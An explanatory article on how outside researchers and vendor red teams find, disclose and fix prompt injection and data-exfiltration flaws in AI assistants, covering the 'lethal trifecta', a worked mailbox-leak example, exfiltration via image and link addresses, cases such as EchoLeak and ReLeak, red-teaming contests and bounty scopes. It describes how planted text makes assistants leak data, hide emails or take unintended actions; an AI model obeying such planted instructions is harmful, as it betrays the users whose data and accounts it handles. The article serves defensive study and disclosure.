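# How independent security researchers and AI companies' red teams fix prompt injection and data leaks in AI assistants

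## What goes wrong in AI assistants and who works on it

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Microsoft 365 Copilot, is software built around a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict which text comes next. The first assistants did little more than answer questions in a chat window, but current ones also read their users' email and files, browse the web, run code and send messages. Anyone who can put text in front of an assistant, for instance by emailing its user, can therefore try to give it instructions, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. Attackers often use it to extract the user's private data, which researchers call data exfiltration.

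Many of the people who find such flaws do not work for the vendor, the company that makes or runs the assistant. The vendor's staff then have to confirm the flaw, fix it and check that the fix works.

### One stream of text

When a user asks an assistant to summarize a web page, the software around the model combines the vendor's standing instructions, the user's request and the page's text into one prompt, which the model receives as a long sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words). Developers tag each part to mark its source, and they train the model to follow the user and to treat fetched pages only as information. But the tags are also tokens in that sequence, and the model has only learned from training to follow them, so it sometimes fails to.

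In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a simple example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C. A recruiter uses a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, and a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The model then runs the candidate's data as an instruction.

Programmers met a similar problem decades ago in SQL injection, where a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls naming prompt injection after it. But the fix for SQL injection doesn't work for LLMs. A database engine distinguishes commands from values, so a programmer can pass it the visitor's text as a value, which it will never run as a command. An LLM makes no such distinction because it only picks the next token. David C concludes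 that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection the way they learned to prevent SQL injection.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigated why the tags fail so easily. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each kind of tag and trained a small classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which tag was present. Because the words were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening in which every line, including the model's own reasoning, was inside user tags. The classifier still gave the reasoning passages an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning and a 2% probability of being user text. So the model seems to identify a speaker largely by how the text sounds, which an attacker can control.

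That test used one small open model, though the researchers found the same pattern in other models. They also tried 1,000 times to make an agent leak data. The success rate was 2% when the hostile text registered least like the role it was imitating and 70% when it registered most like that role.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in something the assistant will later read for someone else, such as an email, web page, shared document or support ticket. The instructions can be white text on a white background, but they don't need to be hidden. According to Microsoft (2025), they can be in a plain text file, or in an image or sound recording if the model accepts those. Microsoft calls an injection "direct" only when the attacker is the assistant's own user.

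A jailbreak is an attempt by users to make a model ignore its content rules, for example to get a recipe for napalm, and it need not have a victim. Prompt injection always has one because the hidden instructions come from someone other than the user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines the attacker as a third party who is neither the user nor the AI.

Not everyone separates jailbreaking from prompt injection. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two standard reference lists, the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications and MITRE ATLAS, both file jailbreaking under prompt injection. That makes some sense, since both attacks steer a model with crafted text. Willison objects that developers who take prompt injection to mean jailbreaking tend to ignore it, because they see an embarrassing answer as the model maker's problem. It helps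 if anyone reporting a "prompt injection" states who wrote the hostile text and whom it harms.

### What a leak needs

Suppose Marta keeps the accounts of a small firm, and her assistant can search her mailbox and put clickable links in its replies. A stranger sends her an email that looks like a supplier's newsletter. In the middle, the stranger has written instructions for the assistant to look up the firm's bank details in older messages, add them in coded form to the end of a web address, and offer that address as a "read more" link.

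On Monday Marta asks for a summary of her unread mail. The software fetches the newsletter with the rest, and the model treats the planted passage as part of its task. It searches the mailbox, finds the bank details and writes a good summary with one extra link at the bottom, whose address contains those details. When Marta clicks the link, her browser requests that address from the stranger's server, which records it in its log. The stranger now has the bank details without having guessed a password or broken into anything. The page that opens may be an ordinary newsletter.

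The leak needed access to private data (the mailbox), exposure to hostile text (the newsletter) and a way out (the link). Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta, and removing any one part stops the theft. If the assistant cannot search old mail, it has nothing to steal. If it never reads mail from strangers, an attacker cannot give it the order. If it cannot produce a link to an unknown site, the trick may still work on the model, but the bank details stay on Marta's screen. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses older security terms for much the same reasoning. An attacker needs a "source", a way to influence the system, and a "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

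The way out is the exfiltration channel, and Marta's link is one of the weaker ones because she has to click it. Microsoft describes several others:

- An image can do the link's job without a click. The assistant's reply includes a picture whose address contains the stolen data, and the browser requests that address as soon as it displays the reply.
- A tool can carry the data directly, for example one that writes to a public code repository.
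- A covert channel leaks through the mere fact of an action. If an attacker can observe whether the assistant called a certain tool, calling it or not calling it transmits one bit.

Data can leak through channels far from the user's screen, as the newest large case shows. In December 2026, researchers at Cato AI Labs, part of the security company Cato Networks, published three such attack chains in Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name ReLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, each began with an email that the victim did not have to open, because Copilot processed it during a normal request. One chain put data into an image address, and Microsoft's search engine Bing sent the data out by fetching that address. Another had Copilot create a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file with a link inside, and Microsoft's own background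 systems sent the data out by following the link. The last ran code in an isolated environment that turned out to have a route to the internet.

### Why this differs from an ordinary bug

With most software bugs, the same input produces the same failure, so an engineer can repeat the failure, fix the code and confirm that it no longer happens. An LLM's output varies from run to run, so the same attack may succeed only some of the time. Security staff call the share of identical attempts that succeed the reproduction rate. OpenAI reports that one attack on ChatGPT, submitted by outside researchers, worked 50% of the time in testing for one particular request, in which the user broadly asked it to research the day's emails and check every source.

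Attacks that work only some of the time are hard to reproduce but still dangerous. If an attack works half the time, an engineer who tries it three times has a one in eight chance of seeing it fail every time. If it works 10% of the time, there is about a one in three chance that ten tries will all fail, so a vendor who cannot reproduce a report after a handful of tries has learned little. A low success rate doesn't protect users for long either, since an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people. Willison considers stopping 99% of attacks a failing grade in application security.

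The fault is also harder to locate. In 2025 the security company Noma found that Salesforce's assistant could leak sales contacts through an image. The model was at fault because it had followed instructions that a stranger typed into a web form. But Salesforce's list of sites from which its pages could load images still included a domain whose registration had lapsed, and the researchers registered it. Salesforce corrected the list and then restricted the links its agent could produce.

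A similar problem turned up in Claude in 2026. Anthropic had limited Claude's web-reading tool to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, which should have stopped Claude from sending data out in an address it had made up. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched, and the researcher Ayush Paul built a site where Claude's choice of links spelled out the user's name. Willison, who had admired the original design, writes that Anthropic fixed this by no longer letting the tool follow those links. The change did not make the model less likely to follow a stranger's instructions.

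Some attacks exploit a series of faults. The timeline in *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of an earlier attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, lists a prompt-injection filter that the attack bypassed, a link-removal step that missed one style of link, images that loaded automatically, and trusted Microsoft addresses that could relay the data. Fixing any one of these might have broken the chain, but it would have left the other weaknesses in place.

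The model itself is the part least likely to be fully fixed. OpenAI's engineers write that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). Microsoft also assumes that some injections will succeed and designs its products accordingly. Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user did not intend.

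### The people

An independent researcher here means anyone outside the vendor who looks for flaws. Some work alone. Johann Rehberger published a report a day through the first half of August 2025 on products that included ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules, and he spent $500 of his own money to test one of them, the coding agent Devin. Others are academics or write papers with academics. Ye and Cui, for example, list themselves as independent, and their co-author Hadfield-Menell is at MIT. A large share of the cases that make headlines come from the staff of security companies, who have salaries, colleagues and a commercial interest in being noticed. The team behind ReLeak also found EchoLeak, while at Aim Security, which Cato has since bought.

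A vendor's red team attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which the red pieces stood for the enemy. The paper criticizes AI red teams for concentrating on the model and neglecting the system around it. The cases above suggest why that matters, since the weakness was often an old list of trusted sites or an overlooked permission.

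Other staff do the repairs. A security response team, such as the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), receives and checks reports from outside the company. Product engineers are responsible for the software around the model, such as the lists of trusted sites, the rules for fetching pages and the prompts that ask a user to confirm an action. The staff who train the model can make an attack succeed less often, usually by training the model on examples of that attack.

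Unlike outside researchers, a vendor's staff can see the source code, the usage logs and the model's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to users. OpenAI has used this access to automate the search for attacks. It trained an LLM to write injections against the browser agent in its Atlas browser. The LLM tested each draft in a simulator that returned the agent's full reasoning and actions, then revised the draft and tried again. In one resulting attack, an email caused the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI says the system also found strategies that neither its human red team nor outside reports had identified, but only OpenAI can check this claim.

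Logs are just as important for finding out whether criminals exploited a flaw before researchers found it. Microsoft can search its records, but Cato could say only that it was not aware of any customers affected by the ReLeak attacks.

Outside researchers bring different ideas and don't share the assumptions of the people who designed the product. They also test products from many companies. Rehberger kept finding the same few weaknesses in rival companies' tools, a pattern that a team testing only its own assistant would have trouble noticing. Outsiders can publish their findings, while employees usually need permission. The gap in tooling between outsiders and company teams may be narrowing, since Cato's researchers found ReLeak by having AI agents write and test the hostile prompts.

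### From finding to publication

Researchers and vendors work together through coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes it only after a fix or an agreed date. The delay gives the vendor time to protect users before the attack becomes public, while the deadline keeps pressure on the vendor and lets users eventually learn of the risk. Rehberger allowed 90 or 120 days, and Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, found that in "an alarming number of cases" the vendor had not fixed the flaw by then. Willison suspects that most of these flaws could not be fixed without crippling the tool.

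The work usually goes through the same stages. A researcher finds a flaw, gathers proof and reports it. The vendor's staff triage the report, checking whether it is real, new, within the program's rules and urgent, then rate it and sometimes pay for it. Engineers and model trainers build a fix and attack it again, including with variants, which are changed versions of the attack that reach the same result. Then the researcher, the vendor or both publish. For ReLeak, the reports ran from 29 July to 20 August 2026 and Microsoft's patches from 17 September to 15 November, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*. Cato published on 3 December.

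## How vendors organize work with outside researchers

Outside researchers found the ReLeak flaws and reported them to Microsoft. Vendors also seek outside help by inviting chosen researchers to attack a particular product, sponsoring contests, and letting testers try a model before its public release. These arrangements differ mostly in how much the vendor decides in advance.

| Arrangement | Who picks the target | What the researcher can see | What the researcher earns | What the researcher can publish |
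|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open program | The researcher, from the vendor's list | What any customer sees | A reward per valid report, or nothing in a disclosure program | The finding, after a fix or an agreed date |
| Private program | The vendor | Sometimes a model without its usual safeguards | Usually a reward per valid report | Often little, because of a nondisclosure agreement |
| Live hacking event | The vendor, by naming the products | Sometimes source code | A reward per valid report | Usually the finding, after a fix |
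| Public competition | The organizer, through fixed tasks | A simulated assistant | A share of a prize pool | Whatever the rules allow |
| Testing before release | The vendor and the tester together | An unreleased model | A fee, if the tester is a contractor | Whatever the contract allows |

### Open programs

An open program suits someone who has already found a flaw in a product that people use. Whoever discovers the newsletter trick that robbed Marta can report it without an invitation. But outside researchers get no inside access and pay their own expenses. They deal first with triage staff, who may know little about how the engineers built the feature.

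OpenAI runs two open bounty programs. It launched its Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 to complement its existing Security Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026). The security program covers conventional flaws, such as a way to reach data beyond one's permissions. The safety program covers risks that may not count as security vulnerabilities, including injections that hijack another person's agent. It is unclear which program covers a data leak that starts with a prompt injection and ends with a badly configured server. The two teams can pass reports to each other, so a researcher who picks the wrong program need not start again.

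Google split its programs in a similar way. Until 2025 it handled AI flaws inside its Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program, then moved them to a dedicated AI program with clearer rules on scope and rewards, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Arghire's *Google Paid Out $458,000 at Live Hacking Event* reports that the new program does not cover prompt injections or jailbreaks as such, and that Google asks people to report those through the feedback function inside each product. The program does pay when an attack changes a victim's account or data, so where researchers report the same trick may depend on what they could make the assistant do.

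The vendor has little control over what researchers test. It can change the rules or the rewards, but it cannot make anyone test the feature it is most worried about. The other arrangements give it more control.

### Private programs

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety program, but it periodically runs private campaigns on particular kinds of harm, which researchers can apply to join. It cites campaigns on biological risk in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 as examples. These campaigns are probably private because proof of a successful jailbreak would contain the dangerous answer, and a public call for such proof would encourage many people to produce it.

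A vendor can also have a specialist organize the work. Gray Swan, a security company, stress-tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and runs public and private contests. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the public site offers only models with their guardrails on. The private contests sometimes use models without guardrails, and their entrants are vetted and sign nondisclosure agreements. A vendor that tests both versions can learn how much of its protection comes from the guardrails and how much from the model.

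Private work usually goes to people the organizer already trusts. Gray Swan, for example, invites the best performers from its public contests to join paid client work. Researchers who do private work get better access but give up some freedom to publish, which doesn't suit academics who need papers or security companies that want publicity.

### Live hacking events

At a live hacking event, a vendor gathers invited researchers for a few days, points them at certain products and pays for what they find. Google calls its events bugSWAT and held four in 2025:

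| Event | Focus | Reports | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, April | AI | More than 70 | More than $400,000 |
| Sunnyvale, June | Cloud | 130 | $1,600,000 |
| Las Vegas, August | Not stated | 77 | $380,000 |
| Mexico City, October | AI, Android, Cloud and others | 107 | $566,000 |

The average reward in Tokyo was about $5,700 per report, less than half of the roughly $12,300 in Sunnyvale. The German news site heise, in *Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025*, reports that Google paid $890,000 in total for AI flaws that year. If that total includes the Tokyo event, those few days account for nearly half of it. Google's review does not break down the event figures by type of flaw, so it is unclear how many reports involved prompt injection or leaked data.

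Google calls the Tokyo event its "first dedicated AI bugSWAT", but it had invited people to attack its language models before. *We hacked Google's A.I Gemini and leaked its source code* (Carta, 2025), published a few days before that event, describes trips that began in Las Vegas in 2023 and continued to Tokyo and France to find flaws in Gemini for Google's "LLM bugSWAT". Carta and two fellow hackers won an award on a return visit to Las Vegas, and Carta later published an account of how the team extracted part of Gemini's source code, so vendors that run such events do not always keep the results private.

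Arghire reports that 38 researchers spent three days at the Mexico event on training, exchanging knowledge and hacking. The first announcement listed $458,000 in rewards, while Google's later review listed $566,000 "to date", probably because Google was still rating reports after the event.

Vendors can also give guests unusual access. A researcher who attended, and who writes as brutecat, recalls in *Hacking Google with A.I. for $500,000* that Google was willing to show the guests some of its source code. This renewed brutecat's interest in Google after months on other projects. The researcher then used AI to test about 1,500 of Google's programming interfaces and earned $500,000 in bounties. The findings concerned Google's infrastructure in general, not only its assistants. Still, the case suggests that the number of reports filed during an event can understate its value, since some guests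 keep working on the vendor's products afterwards.

Live events suit a vendor with a complicated product and a budget for travel and rewards. They do little for a newcomer with one good finding, who will not be invited.

### How a competition works: LLMail-Inject

Entrants in a competition usually attack a copy the organizers built, so they are unlikely to find a forgotten permission in a real product. But the organizers get thousands of attacks on the same target, which lets them compare defenses.

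Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest is the best documented example. Each entrant played an attacker who could send one email to the user of a simulated email assistant (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, *LLMail-Inject*, 2025). The simulated user then made a fixed request, such as asking for a summary of recent messages. To succeed, the entrant's email had to be among those the software retrieved for the model, get past a defense, and make the assistant send an email with a text and to an address that the organizers had specified. At the highest of the four difficulty levels, the assistant also had to find a profit forecast in another message and include it, as in Marta's case, except that the data left through a tool instead of a link.

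The organizers set up five defenses:

- a text classifier that Microsoft also uses in its products
- a second LLM that judged whether an email contained an attack
- a detector that compared the model's internal activity before and after it read the emails
- "spotlighting", which marks outside text in a distinctive way and tells the model not to obey it
- all of these at once

The first phase had 40 puzzles, each a different combination of level, defense and model. Entrants knew how each defense worked, could try as often as they liked, and learned after each attempt which steps had succeeded. They could not see the assistant's reply, its standing instructions or the exact name of its email tool. The prizes favored teams that solved harder puzzles and solved them early.

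The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025, with 621 registered participants in 292 teams and 370,724 submissions. The organizers then strengthened the defenses, partly by blocking reworded copies of earlier attacks, and reopened the contest for five weeks in March and April 2025. Another 218 people joined, and the second phase added 90,916 submissions.

Fewer than 1% of the first-phase submissions completed every step. About half of the submissions escaped detection, but only 4% of those made the assistant call the email tool, compared with 19% of those the defenses caught. Emails that got the model to act tended to be easier to detect, so attackers had to trade effectiveness against stealth.

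Some teams succeeded through persistence, even though few individual attempts worked. At the level that required stealing data, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, 60% of the teams that tried to beat the text classifier eventually did, compared with 32% for the LLM judge and 17% for all the defenses together. Across the levels, successful teams needed an average of 89 submissions to first beat the classifier and 506 to first beat the judge, although the numbers varied enormously between teams. Stacked defenses therefore seem to make attacks harder, but real attackers, unlike the contestants, have no deadline.

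In the second phase, nobody beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defenses switched on. That is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the organizers had changed six parts of the defenses at once and cannot tell which helped. They had also dropped the level that involved stealing data.

Microsoft told entrants in advance that it would publish their submissions, and it released the platform along with 208,095 distinct attack prompts. It withheld only its own classifier, but published how that classifier labeled every submission. Some of the prize winners became co-authors of the paper. The organizers later replayed the attacks on GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, which was not part of the contest, and 22.8% worked. The model had failed at most 0.2% of the time on earlier agent benchmarks. Those benchmarks contain far fewer attacks, mostly built from fixed templates, and a model can do well on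 them and still fail against an email written by an inventive person.

### Contests run with several companies

Unlike LLMail-Inject, which was one company's contest, Gray Swan's public contests bring together competing model makers, usually with government institutes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment (2025)* describes the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, which Gray Swan held in March and April 2025. Entrants attacked 22 anonymized models, several of them still unreleased. The Decoder reported nearly 2,000 participants, 1.8 million attacks and more than 62,000 successes. Those totals include both indirect injections and attacks typed directly into the chat.

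The prize pool was $171,800. Gray Swan credits the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) as the main sponsor, with additional money from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. The institute also helped calibrate the automated judge and handled appeals from entrants who disputed the judge's rulings. Entrants claimed tens of thousands of successes, and with prize money at stake, it was useful to have a body that sells no model help decide which ones counted.

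Gray Swan's next large contest, late in 2025, dealt only with indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants, competing for $40,000 in prizes, made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered assistants that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In most of them, an attack had to make the assistant do something harmful and also keep any sign of it out of the reply to the user. In one, the user asked for urgent emails, and the attack had to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

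Every model failed at least sometimes, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper and nobody from Google did, so people with a stake in the ranking helped produce it. Their influence was limited because entrants did not know which model they were attacking, and in 39 of the 41 scenarios a program checked whether the harmful action had taken place. The rates are not forecasts of real attacks, because entrants could read the whole conversation before writing their injection and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A stranger emailing Marta would have neither advantage. However, successes kept accumulating at a steady rate until the end, which suggests that more time would have produced more of them.

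Much of a contest's value to a vendor comes from the attack data it receives afterwards. Each company received all the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received everything. The public got the test environment and 95 attacks on the open model Qwen that had not worked on any closed model. Microsoft could release more from LLMail-Inject because its target was a simulation running on two modest models.

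CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. The maker of a weaker model would therefore benefit most from attacks on its rivals' models, but under this way of sharing, it doesn't get them when those models are closed.

Gray Swan later repeated the contest in the first quarter of 2026 and again in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the model developer Reflection AI. The largest edition, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, opened on 20 October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Entrants attacked agents running in the same software that customers use, which makes a contest more like a bug bounty. They could use their own AI agents, but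 a human had to be in charge of each one, and anyone who ignored a misbehaving agent faced a ban.

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work. A Melbourne lawyer with a talent for tricking chatbots was the star of the early contests, but hijacking an agent takes more technical skill.

AI may also replace some outside researchers. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company tested on an internal copy of the late-2025 contest. GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. These are OpenAI's own figures. If they hold up, a company with that much computing power has less need for outsiders to produce large numbers of injections against a known model. It would still need them to find unexpected weaknesses in real products, such as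 a lapsed domain on a list of trusted sites.

### Testing before release

Testing before release can catch flaws before they affect users, while an open program can only help once the product is in use. It also lets the vendor fix problems without a disclosure deadline. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists finding new kinds of risk and finding ways around existing safeguards among the purposes of this work. Testers can find new risks without anyone having planned a test for them. In one case, testers working on GPT-4o's speech features got the model to answer in an imitation of the user's own voice.

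Some of the testers are companies such as Gray Swan, and others are government institutes, which have no product to sell and can have security specialists and AI researchers test the same target. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses and acts for the user, shows why this combination helps. OpenAI says that CAISI found conventional software vulnerabilities and combined them with an agent hijacking attack to get past several AI-based protections. The full attack worked about half the time. CAISI also used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws. A team that tested only the model, or only the software, could easily have rated each weakness as minor.

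OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, while Microsoft needed weeks or months for ReLeak. The comparison is imperfect because the products differ and the one-day figure comes from OpenAI's own account of a partnership it was glad to advertise. But a tester who already works with a vendor's engineers probably spends less time convincing them that a problem is real.

Anthropic has a similar relationship with the institutes. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, says OpenAI and Anthropic have both published posts on security improvements that followed from CAISI's research with UK AISI. In cases like these, the public learns about a flaw mainly from the company whose product had it.

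Early testing covers only the product as it stood at the time. An assistant that was safe because it could not read email may become unsafe when the vendor connects it to a mailbox.

### From the inbox to the in-house red team

A vendor's red team should learn from outside researchers' reports, because one vulnerability usually offers a clue to others. How red teams do this is the least visible part of the collaboration.

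At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Bug Bounty teams triage the reports. When the company's own automated red team finds attacks, OpenAI says it trains the next version of the agent against them and uses the records of each attack to improve monitoring, the agent's standing instructions and other safeguards. It says it can also apply this process to techniques it sees real attackers using. OpenAI says it has found strategies missing from outside reports, which implies that somebody compares its findings with those reports. But in these posts it has not said which team hands a bounty report to the red team, whether every valid injection becomes training material, or whether it tells the researcher when one does.

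Google's review of 2025 likewise describes its programs, including where the AI program sits, but not how a finding from Tokyo reaches the internal red team that attacks Gemini. Arghire's article doesn't identify who reads the injection reports that users send through the feedback function.

At Microsoft, MSRC receives the reports, but LLMail-Inject shows more clearly how a finding is used. Microsoft employees helped run the contest, and the organizers built the second phase's blocklist from the first phase's attacks. Anthropic's work with outside researchers is also visible mainly through contests. Three of its employees are co-authors of the paper by Dziemian and colleagues, and the company receives the attacks on its own models. Its evaluations have also used Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan built. Neither paper describes what happens to a single bug report at either company,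 so a researcher who reports a flaw in one assistant should not assume that the vendor's other product teams will hear of it.

A vendor's red team sometimes tests another company's system. OpenAI had GPT-Red attack an AI-run vending machine built by Andon Labs and located in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, GPT-Red attacked the live machine, cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and canceling another customer's order. OpenAI reported the flaws, and new safeguards were still being tested when it published its post in July 2026.

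## Checking whether a vendor accepts the finding

A researcher who finds a flaw without being invited to test the product has to work out where to report it and whether the vendor will accept the report. Acceptance depends mostly on the program's scope, meaning the products and kinds of flaw it covers. Scopes differ enough that one vendor may pay for a report of an attack that another would reject.

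### Finding the channel

The quickest place to look is a file called security.txt, which companies can publish on their websites to tell researchers where to send reports. In April 2025, OpenAI's file listed its page on Bugcrowd, a company that hosts bounty programs, along with an email address, an encryption key and a link to its disclosure policy. A vendor without this file may have a page on Bugcrowd or a similar platform, such as HackerOne or Huntr, or a policy that a web search will find. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) searched all these places for the policies of 264 AI vendors, then checked each company's own website, for *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*.

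Links to a vendor's reporting program can go out of date. In May 2026 Anthropic closed its vulnerability disclosure program, which did not pay for reports, and sent researchers to its bounty program on HackerOne. Program rules also change often. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* lists 16 revisions since it began in October 2023. Researchers should save a copy of the rules on the day they report, because that version usually decides the case. Anthropic applies the policy in force when it received the report. Under Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, a researcher who reports a flaw in a product outside the program gets nothing even if Microsoft adds the product later.

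Researchers may also be unsure which company to tell, because many assistants run on another company's model. Microsoft asks researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI. Piao and colleagues recommend that application makers either pass such reports on or name the AI services they depend on. When in doubt, the company whose product exposed the data is probably the better one to tell first, because it can often close the channel the data leaked through, whatever the model does.

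### What 264 vendors put in writing

Piao and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh studied how many AI vendors have rules for flaws of this kind. They compiled a list of 264 companies from product lists in nine AI categories by the market research company Gartner. They included only companies that build products with substantial AI in them, which excluded, for example, a shop with a chatbot on its website.

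They found 168 policies or contact notices and recorded which standard elements each contained, such as a scope or a reward table. Forty-eight vendors mentioned AI flaws. They split the relevant parts of those vendors' policies into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. To check the sorting, two of the researchers independently sorted the same 100 passages and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They also used archived copies to trace how the 48 vendors' policies had changed up to August 2025.

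Of the 264 vendors, 96 (36%) had no reporting channel, not even an email address for security reports. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% took reports without paying, and the rest gave only a contact. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws. Among the companies that make the models, 48% mentioned AI flaws and only 8% lacked a channel.

The researchers then counted how often the policies accepted or refused particular kinds of flaw:

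| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Acting beyond one's permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Copying the model (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Disclosure of information | 7 | 2 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Only 14 of the 264 vendors took a position on prompt injection. The count also combines instructions hidden by a stranger with those typed by the user, so the four refusals may not concern hijacked assistants. Vendors were most willing to accept a flaw they had described by its result, such as access to another customer's data, and less willing to accept one they had described by its technique. A report titled "a stranger's email makes the assistant send out the user's bank details" may therefore be more likely to be accepted than one titled "prompt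 injection in the email summary".

Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles:

- **Proactive (46 vendors).** These vendors address AI flaws and offer some way to report them. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, encourage reports and explain what they want. Another 29 simply list AI products or kinds of flaw. The other eight, including OpenAI at the time, sent AI reports to a separate channel that paid nothing.
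- **Silent (115 vendors).** They accept security reports but don't mention AI. For 49 of them, the platform that hosts their program has added AI flaws to its own submission form.
- **Restrictive (103 vendors).** Seven refuse AI reports, among them the travel site Tripadvisor. The other 96 are the vendors without a channel.

"Restrictive" is a harsh word for the last group, since many of those 96 may be young companies that have not got round to it. A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may still fix one. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had such a policy but patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code on the user's machine. For 211 of the 264 vendors, or four in five, a researcher could not tell from the written rules whether the company would accept an AI flaw.

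The study also covers only what vendors wrote, not how they treated reports, and it leaves out the rules of private programs. Some of its early dates look doubtful. For example, it says the software company Asana accepted prompt injection in 2020, but Willison coined the term in 2022. The bigger problem now is that several of the largest vendors have changed their rules since August 2025.

### Four current programs

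The table compares the latest versions of the Microsoft and Anthropic rules described above with the rules of OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty and Google's AI program. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* described the Google program at its launch.

| Program | A stranger's text hijacks a user's assistant | A user jailbreaks the model | Easy to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
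| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Yes, if it causes a harmful action or leaks sensitive data | No, apart from private campaigns | The attack must work at least 50% of the time |
| Google AI program, October 2025 | Yes, if it changes the victim's account or data, or leaks sensitive data | No, use the feedback function in the product | An injection without such an effect does not count |
| Microsoft Copilot bounty, October 2026 | Yes, if it affects the security of someone other than the attacker | No, report it as "AI derived harm" | Personal accounts only |
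| Anthropic bug bounty, May 2026 | Not mentioned | No, send it by email or apply to a separate program | The program is for flaws in infrastructure and code |

OpenAI has changed the most. In July 2024 it asked researchers to report problems with its models through an online form and promised no payment. Its 2026 bug bounty program covers agents that act for the user, including the Atlas browser and the coding agent Codex, and the connectors that link ChatGPT to other services, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI may also accept a flaw outside its listed categories if it leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix.

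Google excludes prompt injection unless the attack does real damage. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* mentions two of Google's examples of qualifying bugs. One is an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other makes an assistant summarize someone's email and send the summary to the attacker. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which applied before October 2025, already accepted hidden injections that changed a victim's account but did not list data leaks among the prompt attacks. The managers of the new program admitted that the old scope "wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

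The personal-account rule in Microsoft's Copilot program excludes Microsoft 365 Copilot, the work version in which Cato found the ReLeak flaws. Microsoft ran a separate bounty for that product from 17 February to 18 March 2026, but only for participants in its Zero Day Quest live hacking event. Anyone else can still report a flaw in it, and may get something under Microsoft's standard award policy. TechRadar's *Microsoft will expand bug bounties* describes another route, "In Scope by Default", which lets researchers submit critical flaws in any Microsoft product or service, including those that had no bounty before.

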